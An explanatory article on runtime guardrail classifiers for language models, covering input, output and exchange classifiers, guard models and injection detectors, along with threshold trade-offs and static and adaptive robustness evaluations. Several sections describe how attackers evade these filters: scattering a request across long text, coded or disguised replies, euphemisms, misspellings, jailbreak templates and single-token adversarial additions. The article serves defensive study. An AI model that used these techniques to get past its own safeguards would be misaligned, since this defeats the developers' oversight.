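# Runtime guardrail classifiers for language models and how they hold up under adaptive attack

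## What is a guardrail classifier and what is it meant to stop?

A guardrail classifier is a model or filter, separate from the large language model that generates the text, that screens messages at run time and blocks those that aren't allowed. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants use these classifiers to block requests for forbidden help and replies that contain it. Most score each message and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Some, called guard models, are themselves language models fine-tuned or prompted for the task.

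What a guardrail classifier is meant to stop varies by product and has changed over time. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built at OpenAI to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Developers of the most capable models now worry at least as much about dangerous knowledge. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company screens its Claude Fable models for offensive hacking techniques, biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons, a narrow set of methods for building advanced language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

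### One message through a guarded system

Suppose a pharmacology student uploads an article about a plant toxin and asks a chatbot to explain it. Before the main model generates anything, an input classifier scores the request. On the Fable models, this check covers everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the student never typed can trigger a block. If the score is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the request passes and the main model begins its reply.

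An output classifier now scores the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), it produces a new score at every token (a word or a fragment of one), estimating from the text so far whether the complete reply will be harmful. The score stays low while the reply explains what the toxin does to the body. If the reply turns to how to extract the toxin and the score crosses the threshold, the system cuts the text off at that point.

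Products differ in what they show the student next. In the simplest version, a stock apology replaces the reply, as in the illustration in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The Fable models can instead pass most blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. If the block comes mid-reply, that model can continue from the partial text (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the reply or resumes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

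The pipeline fits in one formula. Let $x$ be everything the main model reads and $y = M(x)$ its reply. The input classifier assigns a score $s_{\text{in}}(x)$, the output classifier a score $s_{\text{out}}(y)$, and each has its own threshold, $\tau_{\text{in}}$ and $\tau_{\text{out}}$. The system returns

$$
R(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } s_{\text{in}}(x) < \tau_{\text{in}} \text{ and } s_{\text{out}}(y) < \tau_{\text{out}} \\ \text{block} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
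$$

If the output classifier works token by token, the second condition requires the score to stay below $\tau_{\text{out}}$ at every position in the reply. An exchange classifier scores the reply together with the user's message, so $s_{\text{out}}(y)$ becomes $s_{\text{out}}(x, y)$.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the same arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(*P*))), where *P* is the prompt and each filter either returns its text unchanged or replaces it. The paper therefore counts an attack as successful only if the prompt passes the first filter, the reply passes the second, and the reply is harmful. Many earlier studies attacked the model without filters, so their success rates may overstate what an attacker could achieve against a deployed product.

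The formula assumes that blocking takes effect immediately, but in real software it may not. While Anthropic was testing an early version of its classifiers, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues recount that one report looked like a complete break of the system until an investigation traced it to this error.

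### Why developers add a second system

Developers also train the main model to decline forbidden requests. That training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, whereas a guardrail leaves the weights alone and works on the text (or, in some designs, the internal activity) that passes through. It can be hard to tell from outside whether the model or the guardrail blocked a request. Anthropic's programming interface returns the same "refusal" signal in both cases, and Bricken and colleagues tell programmers to look for an extra category label that identifies a classifier block. Without such a label, a tester's count of refusals combines those from both systems.

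One practical reason to keep the classifier separate from the model is that it can be repaired quickly. In June 2026 it emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier against that technique by the end of the month. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology content, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier, so that far fewer health and classroom questions set it off.

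Separate guardrails also let a company sell one model under several sets of rules. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public behind strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Training can also provide this flexibility. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

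Attackers have routinely broken models' trained refusals. The Claude model that Sharma and colleagues tested refused 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them. On OpenAI's fixed set of attack prompts, the refusals of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, held between 6% and 59% of the time, depending on the topic. Those figures make Sol look weaker than it is, because OpenAI had automated attackers write the prompts against its earlier models. Astra's refusals held at least 91% of the time on the same prompts, so the case for guardrails now depends less on the weakness of trained refusals and more on the chance that classifiers and trained refusals fail on different inputs. For this reason, OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers, hoping to make their errors less correlated.

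### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Guardrails face two families of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to make the model give help that its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page, email or file for the user's AI assistant to read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and also separates the two by the harm they cause. Jailbreaks usually aim at content that is harmful to the public at large, while injections aim to harm a particular person, for instance by leaking private data, deleting files or sending emails in that person's name.

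A classifier trained on forbidden topics will probably give a low score to a hidden instruction to forward a user's invoices to a stranger, because the instruction contains nothing about weapons or drugs. For example, the checks on the Fable models cover files and search results, where attackers hide injections, but the categories Anthropic lists for them are hacking, biology, model development and reasoning extraction. Catching an injection requires a classifier (or a main model) trained to recognise instructions that do not come from the user.

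Sources use the term "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI calls it "direct" when a user tries to override the developer's instructions and "indirect" when the attack comes from a third party. Under the division Nasr and colleagues use, the direct kind is closer to a jailbreak because no third party is involved.

Jailbreaks also vary in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor ones, which get a reply that was probably harmless anyway, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues explain why with the example of a non-expert who wants a chatbot's help to build something like a chemical weapon. This person needs reliable answers because they cannot check them, a method that works on nearly every question because the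 project has many steps, and detailed, specific answers because general knowledge is not enough. A universal jailbreak meets all three needs, unlike a trick that extracts one fact once.

### Thresholds and error rates

A classifier can fail in two directions. It can miss an attack, or it can commit a false refusal, the blocking of a legitimate request. Understanding AI, in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, gave a memorable case from Fable 5's first days, when the question "What is protein?" was enough to move the conversation to a weaker model. (The question soon got a normal answer.)

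The developer's choice of threshold determines how the two errors trade off. The following table gives invented counts for one guarded system that receives 200 jailbreak attempts and 10,000 legitimate requests, first with a high threshold and then with a low one.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that a classifier blocks | 150 | 190 |
| Attempts that pass but get no harmful reply | 20 | 4 |
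| Attempts that pass and get a harmful reply | 30 | 6 |
| Legitimate requests that a classifier blocks | 20 | 300 |
| **Detection rate** (blocked attempts ÷ all attempts) | 75% | 95% |
| **Attack success rate** (harmful replies ÷ all attempts) | 15% | 3% |
| **False refusal rate** (blocked legitimate requests ÷ all legitimate requests) | 0.2% | 3% |
| **Flag rate** (all blocks ÷ all traffic) | 1.7% | 4.8% |

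Lowering the threshold cuts successful attacks to a fifth and multiplies false refusals by fifteen. Anthropic deliberately makes this trade by blocking a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a developer has to retrain the classifier so that its scores better separate harmful from harmless text.

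The detection rate and the attack success rate do not add up to 100%, because an attack can pass the classifier and still fail. In the table's first column, 50 attempts pass, but 20 of them yield nothing useful, either because the main model refuses or because the prompt is so contorted that the answer is worthless. Xin and colleagues found attacks of the second kind, which passed filters more often but extracted less. Published success rates also use different denominators. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of attempts, while Xin and colleagues divide by the number of forbidden goals. An attacker who is allowed many attempts per goal will look far more successful when success is measured per goal.

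Persistence matters because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.97^{100}$, about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, since a prompt that failed once will often fail again and a clever attacker learns from each failure, but more attempts still raise the chance of at least one success. OpenAI's tests with attackers who adjust over several turns therefore count the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a given budget.

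Because harmful messages are rare, even a low false refusal rate can mean that nearly all the messages a classifier blocks are legitimate. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the classifier with the low threshold would block 95 attacks and about 30,000 legitimate requests out of a million messages.

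### What the attacker knows

All of these rates depend on the attacker. A static test uses attack prompts fixed before the defence was chosen, often ones that worked against older models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, using its responses or knowledge of its design. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks measure robustness, and that researchers have come to test language-model defences with old prompt collections or search programs not tuned to the defence.

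They also sort attackers by access. With full ("white-box") access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to a prompt would change the result. At the next level, the attacker can only send queries but gets back numerical scores, which show whether an attempt came close. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output, which for a classifier is "blocked" or "not blocked".

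Nasr and colleagues define these levels for a single target model, but a guarded system contains several models, and an attacker may have different access to each. For example, Meta has published the weights of its guard model Llama Guard, so anyone attacking a product that runs an unmodified copy has full access to the guard even if the main model is secret. When the Fable 5 classifiers block a programmer's request, the programmer receives a category such as "cyber" or "bio" but no score, which is slightly more information than the bare minimum. Hired testers often get more access than real attackers do. The private firms that tested Astra could see blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, and some of OpenAI's own testers worked with the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

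Researchers and AI companies disagree about how much effort to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power, following the custom in computer security that a defence should survive an opponent who knows how it works. In their view, a defence that can be broken by a cluster of processors running for a day is not secure in the strict sense. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any system of this type, so both companies aim to make them slow and expensive to find. The first standard seems right for a patient state agency, but requiring a few days of effort may be enough to stop an impulsive amateur. A success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker's access and budget.

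### From moderation tools to frontier models

Guardrail classifiers grew out of content moderation. In August 2022, Markov and colleagues described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an online interface that checks text against a fixed list of harm categories. They intended it for both the inputs and outputs of language models. In *Llama Guard* (December 2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues argued that such tools suited AI conversations poorly because they judged users and assistants by the same test, enforced one fixed policy, could not be retrained by customers and used small models. The team, at Meta, instead fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters as the guard and published its weights. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 narrowed the target to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year later, in *Constitutional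 Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Persic and colleagues introduced exchange classifiers, two-stage screening and probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations instead of text. OpenAI added its own activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was running classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and OpenAI was scanning all conversations with Astra, using a fast classifier to pick out sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model to decide what to block.

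## How are input and output classifiers built?

The simplest guardrails contain no trained model. Wang and colleagues mention a detector that finds phone numbers and email addresses with regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters. Meta's Code Shield, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), uses a static analysis library to find insecure passages in code a model writes. These tools work because phone numbers and unsafe function calls have recognisable forms. Guardrails that judge meaning rely on a trained model, since a request for help with a poison, for example, can take almost any form. The main designs differ in the model's training data, its size, what it returns and how much of the conversation it reads.

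### Small detectors for injections and jailbreaks

The smallest of these models are encoders, which read a text and return a label instead of generating words. Meta made its first Prompt Guard in 2024 by fine-tuning mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual encoder with 86 million parameters, to recognise direct jailbreaks and injections hidden in third-party material. Its successor comes in the same size and in a 22-million-parameter version for developers who need only English and can accept a slightly lower detection rate. According to Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the newer models no longer label injections separately and instead label every text "benign" or "malicious". The probability of "malicious" serves as the score.

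Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, less than a page of English. Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel, which probably misses some instructions that look suspicious only when two segments are read together. The detector was trained on known attacks, so it looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, which a plainly worded question about nerve agents does not contain. *Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, says the detector is not designed to judge a model's replies.

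Most developers of these detectors have published their models without the training data. Li and Liu (2024) reported in *InjecGuard* that Meta and the security company Protect AI had both done this, and released their own detector with its full training recipe. They renamed it in the published paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Li and Liu fine-tuned an encoder from the same family as Meta's on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, drawn mostly from 20 public datasets. The public data contained few injections in formats such as spreadsheets and log files, so they used a language model to write 435 more samples in 17 formats.

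Li and Liu also show how a detector of this kind can learn to rely on single words. Words like "ignore" are common in injections and rarer in ordinary requests, so a classifier can do well in training by reacting to the word alone. When they gave Protect AI's detector the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", it put nearly all its weight on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. Better training data did not fix this. Adding the 435 samples to PIGuard's training set raised the share of attacks it caught from 70% to 76%, but lowered the share of harmless sentences with trigger words that it let through from 75% to 64%.

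To correct this, Li and Liu fed the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts around the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and trained a new detector from scratch. The new detector let through 87% of the harmless trigger-word sentences and caught 77% of attacks. Further training the old detector on the same texts raised its pass rate only to 68%, so the bias seems hard to remove once a model has learned it.

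### Guard models with a list of harms

Llama Guard and similar classifiers classify messages by their subject more than by the tactics they use. Inan and colleagues trained the original Llama Guard on about 14,000 labelled prompts and replies. Its input is a list of harm categories followed by the conversation. Its output is "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the categories involved. The probability that the first word will be "unsafe" serves as a score, and operators can set a threshold for it. Because the category list is part of the input, an operator can remove or reword a category without retraining the model, although the model's classification of each category is still based on the examples Meta labelled.

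Other developers have adopted the design with variations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters, and Llama Guard 4 has twelve billion and reads images as well as text. Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from two to 27 billion parameters, gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a text breaks a stated rule. WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 87,000 examples and gives separate verdicts on whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The refusal verdict helps researchers determine why an attack failed. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer is supported by the documents it draws on. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle grade, "controversial", for texts that only a strict operator would block, and one version scores replies token by token.

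A guard of this type can judge a reply together with the question that prompted it, which a small encoder can't do. It is much weaker at detecting anything outside its list of harm categories. When Li and Liu asked Llama Guard 3 to identify injections, it caught 28% of them, although it has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as PIGuard's encoder. This is more likely due to its training on harm categories than to the use of a language model. An injection need not mention a harmful subject, and GPT-4o, a general chatbot model that Li and Liu prompted for the same job, caught 79%.

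### Models that read the policy

A third approach gives a reasoning model the rules each time it classifies a text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that take a written policy and a text and return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. The text can be a user's message, a model's reply or a whole conversation. The policy can cover any subject, and OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for reviews that are probably fake.

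OpenAI contrasts this with how it built its older moderation classifiers. People labelled thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier, which never saw the policy, had to infer the rules from what the blocked examples had in common. When the policy changed, the company had to label new examples and train again. The new models are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching human experts' verdicts. OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner's rules by giving it a new policy document, without retraining it.

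OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of how well such a model follows policies it has just read. The model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its verdict was right under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did this on 46% of texts and the smaller on 44%, compared with about 32% for the general models from which OpenAI made them and 52% for Safety Reasoner. These scores understate how often the models are right on a single policy. For example, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent. The gain over the general models is still large, so the extra training evidently taught the models something about applying rules.

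Flexible classifiers can also be less accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends training one for complex risks. It also warns that the model's written reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy, so the explanation is a less reliable guide to the verdict than it seems.

Another risk of a guard that follows written instructions is that it may obey instructions in the text it is judging. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its safeguard models print a phrase that higher-ranking instructions had forbidden. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller 51%, both somewhat less than the general models they came from. These tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so they are only indirect evidence about classification. They suggest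 that the specialised training did not make the models more resistant to this kind of attack.

### From a written constitution to a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine a written policy with dedicated training. Sharma and colleagues first prompted a language model to act as the classifier, then switched to fine-tuning, partly because it let them correct specific weaknesses and partly because a specialised model can be smaller. In their comparison, adding worked examples to the prompt helped, but a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did not match a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

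The process starts with the constitution, a document in ordinary language that lists forbidden and permitted content. The published example covers chemical weapons. Its forbidden part names acquisition, production, formulation and delivery for the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as ways around export and supplier checks. The permitted part is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as the colours of fireworks and school laboratory work, and other harmless subjects, such as gardening and making a sandwich. It also includes many crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an ID and running a phishing scam, because the classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons content. The main model's own training has to deal with everything else.

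Some of the permitted entries use phrases from the forbidden list in harmless contexts, such as the purification of natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. They presumably serve the same purpose as PIGuard's 1,000 extra texts, which is to teach the classifier that a phrase is not harmful in itself.

A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to assist without refusing, then uses the constitution to generate training data. It writes questions for each category and both harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would train the classifier to flag refusals as harmful. The team then augmented the data by rewriting each example while keeping its meaning and therefore its label. They translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the surrounding instructions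 and applied known jailbreak styles, alone and in combination. Detection generally improved as they added more kinds of rewriting.

For the prototype that outside testers attacked, the team also used a model to generate new jailbreaks from descriptions of old ones. They left this step out of the later chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were so close to the forbidden categories that they blurred the boundary the classifier was meant to learn. Both versions also used ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from its customers' conversations.

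Adding harmless examples generated from the permitted half of the constitution improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the classifier already trained on a pool of ordinary text. Sharma and colleagues limit the number of false refusals, then choose the thresholds that catch the most attacks within that limit. A classifier that gives school chemistry high scores needs a high threshold to stay within the limit, so it misses attacks that score below it. Once the classifier has learned from the harmless examples to score school chemistry low, the threshold can be lowered to catch more attacks. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the limits included an increase of at most half a percentage point in refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

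Classifiers did best when the team fine-tuned them from a model that had only been pretrained. A finished chatbot has already been trained to treat some content as harmful, which interferes when the constitution defines harm differently. For instance, it may treat any talk of explosives as forbidden.

To classify an input, the system places the entire conversation so far inside a fixed template. The template states the task and ends just before the verdict, so the classifier's prediction of the next words becomes the verdict on whether the input was harmful. This method uses what the classifier has already learned about language, and it worked better than attaching a separate scoring layer. The input classifier also learned to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, whatever the code is for. Its main weakness is that it makes its decision before the model has replied.

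### Scoring a reply as it appears

Sharma and colleagues added a small scoring layer to their output classifier to produce its token-by-token scores. Let $y_{1:t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of a reply that is $T$ tokens long, and let $h$ be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The score $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate, from $y_{1:t}$ alone, of the probability that $h = 1$. Training minimises

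$$
\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(y_{1:T}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[-h\log p_t - (1-h)\log(1-p_t)\bigr].
$$

The sum penalises the classifier at every position where its estimate differs from the final label. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, trains it to keep predicting the next token like an ordinary language model, which discourages overfitting to the labels.

Cunningham and colleagues point out a problem with this arrangement. The label applies to the whole reply, but many harmful replies begin harmlessly. Suppose an opening paragraph describes what a plant toxin does to the body, and a share $q$ of the training replies that begin this way go on to give extraction steps. At those positions the average penalty is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. If half of these replies go on to give the steps, the classifier learns to give the harmless paragraph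 a score of 0.5.

Sharma and colleagues adjusted how they compute $p_t$ during training. The obvious choice is the scoring layer's current output, $\sigma(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is its raw score and $\sigma$ squeezes that into the range from 0 to 1. The alternative is the highest output so far. That fits the way the system works in practice, since one early spike is enough to end the answer. But training on the maximum is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token influences each update. So they blended the two,

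$$
p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t}\sigma(z_\tau),
$$

and raised $\omega$ steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The classifier thus begins with the stable version and finishes with the realistic one.

Streaming reduces accuracy somewhat. In the team's tests, the template method they used for inputs also did better than the scoring layer on outputs, though by a smaller margin. They chose the scoring layer for outputs because it made token-by-token operation simpler.

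The cut may also come too late, after the user has received something harmful. To check, the team took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. Where only the output classifier had flagged the reply, they cut it at the token that crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text up to that point. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the user would already have received something harmful. These cases are in addition to the 3.3% of attempts that neither classifier blocked, though some of those may have yielded nothing dangerous. The attempts came from a fixed collection, so an attacker who knew about the cut-off and tried to get the important part out first might do better.

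### Why a reply has to be read with its question

An output classifier of this kind never sees the user's message, and much text makes sense only as an answer to a question. "About forty minutes, then let it cool before you add the rest" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for something dangerous, and the classifier can't tell which without the question. An attacker can exploit this by having the model disguise its answer in a way that the earlier conversation explains.

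Sharma and colleagues anticipated that replies could be disguised, so they trained the input classifier to block attempts to establish a code. The defence against disguised replies then depended entirely on the input classifier detecting the set-up, and further testing at Anthropic found that it could fail to do so. Cunningham and colleagues describe two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, and they could have the model disguise its reply. Together these defeat both classifiers, because the input classifier does not recognise the scattered request and the output classifier checks a reply whose meaning depends on that request.

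Such tricks also make the main model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who can't check the answers would have trouble with either, but the gap between the two worried the team because somebody may well find another trick that lowers accuracy even less.

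The exchange classifier, which they introduced in January 2026, replaces the separate input and output checks with a single model that reads both sides of the conversation. It first scores the user's message alone, as an input classifier does. As the main model generates its reply, the classifier scores the message and the partial reply together after each batch of new tokens. In the notation above, it computes $s(x, y_{1:t})$, where $x$ is everything the main model has read and $t$ grows from 0 as the reply gets longer.

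Because of that overlap, an input classifier trained in the usual way already worked well as an exchange classifier, so the team used it without special training. The system stores the results of its computation on earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation from the start for each batch.

Reading the prompt and reply together helps a classifier catch requests split into pieces as well as disguised replies. To answer a split request, the main model often has to reassemble it, which reveals the hidden request a few lines into the reply. The reassembled text also tends to resemble the coded messages that the classifier has learned to block. In tests, human attackers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query as with the older pair of classifiers.

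The new design uses about 50% more compute than that pair because a larger model now has to monitor every reply. Anthropic's later versions use probes and cascades to reduce this. The design still judges one conversation at a time, so it can't connect the parts of a project that someone spreads over many separate chats, each harmless when read alone.

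## How is robustness measured, and what do fixed test sets miss?

Most published evidence about guardrail classifiers comes from static tests. Three evaluations published in November and December 2025 used mainly static tests, and together they covered most of the open guard models described above. Their results seem to conflict. For example, the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 99% of the plainly harmful prompts in one evaluation and 22% of the harmful prompts in another.

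### Three static evaluations

Xin and colleagues tested whole pipelines in December 2025. They merged five public collections of harmful requests, removed near-duplicates and kept 417, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. They used ten published jailbreak methods to attack seven main models, including GPT-4o, but did not try every method on every model. The attacks targeted the main models without accounting for the filters, and the team lacked the resources for large numbers of attempts. Six filters screened the results: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, the detector now called PIGuard, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 prompted as a classifier, and GradSafe, which examines the gradients a prompt produces inside a language model.

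Nearly every attack method was caught by at least one filter, but the filters differed widely in how much they let through. One method, which disguises the request as a programming task, got harmful replies from GPT-4o for 71% of the requests when no filter was used. GradSafe let through all of these attempts, OpenAI's endpoint 41%, Llama Guard 13%, o3 2% and Prompt Guard none. An attempt that passes a filter can still fail to get a harmful reply. Another method got 27% of its attempts past OpenAI's endpoint but no harmful replies from the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

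Counting an attack as caught when at least one filter flags it can also overstate how well filters recognise attacks, because Prompt Guard flagged almost every attack but also essentially all the harmless requests. The result for o3 is better evidence that filters can recognise these attacks. It let through fewer than 5% of them in most cases and flagged 14% of the harmless requests, which the team had deliberately matched to harmful ones.

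In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested guard models without a main model. They gave 100 blatantly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones to each of 13 guard models and to Mistral, a general chat model they tested under two different instructions. They then altered the wording with misspellings, disguised keywords, ciphers and euphemisms, or placed the requests inside known jailbreaks. A miss in this study means only that the guard failed, since a main model might still have refused or misunderstood the request.

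Llama Guard 3, by far the most downloaded guard at the time, missed 1% of the plainly worded harmful requests and 32% of the same requests phrased as euphemisms. It missed 20% when the testers picked the most effective kind of misspelling for each request. IBM's Granite Guardian models missed almost no misspelled requests, but one of them flagged between 40% and 62% of the harmless requests when those were misspelled too, apparently because it had learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of danger. The study also included a test that was not static, in which an automated search with full access to the guards' weights fooled them 44.5% of the time on average by adding a single token.

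Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models once each on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, separating familiar prompts from new ones. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts. The other 145 were written for the study, many of them framed as business or research questions. The new prompts were not adapted to any guard's verdicts, so this was also a static test.

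The first two columns of figures below are Young's accuracies, which count both blocked harmful prompts and admitted harmless ones as correct. They are not quite comparable, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. The last two columns therefore give the share of harmful prompts each guard caught, estimated from his totals. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many of those 10 harmless prompts each guard admitted.

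| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
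| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three classifiers that scored highest on public prompts really did do much worse on the new ones. Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten harmful public prompts but about one in three of the new ones. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, so its apparent drop of 26 points disappears when the harmless prompts are excluded.

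That low figure is probably related to the content of the prompts. Bassani and Sanchez used requests that explicitly name the kinds of harm described in Llama Guard's categories. Most of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreak texts that users had posted online. These often consist mainly of instructions telling the model to ignore its rules, which the categories do not cover.

### What a high score can hide

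The best explanation for some high scores is that the guard was trained on the test prompts. Public attack prompts are easy to collect, but most training data is unpublished, so outsiders have to infer memorisation from a guard's behaviour. Bassani and Sanchez did this with a well-known jailbreak that sets a request inside nested fictional scenes. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of unsafe requests set inside this jailbreak, but three of them also flagged at least 92% of harmless ones. When the researchers reworded the jailbreak but kept its logic, the models missed between 29% and 98% of the unsafe requests, counting the best of five variants for each. The models seem to have learned the jailbreak's wording rather than how to find the request inside it.

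Young's results are weaker evidence of memorisation, as he acknowledges. The new prompts were unfamiliar, but he had also designed them to be subtle. In one published example, a person claiming to be a vendor asks how to get into a company's supplier database, and a classifier with no information about the person or the company has little basis for deciding whether to block the request. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. A fairer test of leakage would compare old and new prompts of equal difficulty.

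*GuardNet* (2026) reports that Protect AI's injection detector scored perfectly on a test set that overlapped with public data but scored zero on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The paper attributes the difference to memorisation. But JailbreakBench's requests are plainly worded, and injection detectors are not built to catch such requests, so the zero may show only that the benchmark tests a different task.

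Scores are also high because most attack prompts were made to beat an undefended model. These prompts don't need to look innocent to a filter, and many look bizarre. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports tests of a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. At the same threshold, the filter stopped all 100 prompts that carried a fixed string of odd characters but none of 100 prompts from a search that took the filter into account and kept to fluent English.

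The choice of main model can also mislead. In *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attack methods on 11 models, using the same 100 harmful requests. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55% of the requests when they were asked plainly, but to only 25% on average under the 16 methods that need no access to its weights. In many cases it failed to decode the disguised request. An attack that looks weak in such a test may work much better against a stronger model behind the same guard.

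Average miss rates can also mislead, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Bassani and Sanchez put each of 100 unsafe requests into 84 jailbreak templates. Llama Guard 3 missed only 10% of the resulting prompts, but for every request, at least one template got past it. An attacker who could try all 84 templates would therefore have evaded the guard on every request.

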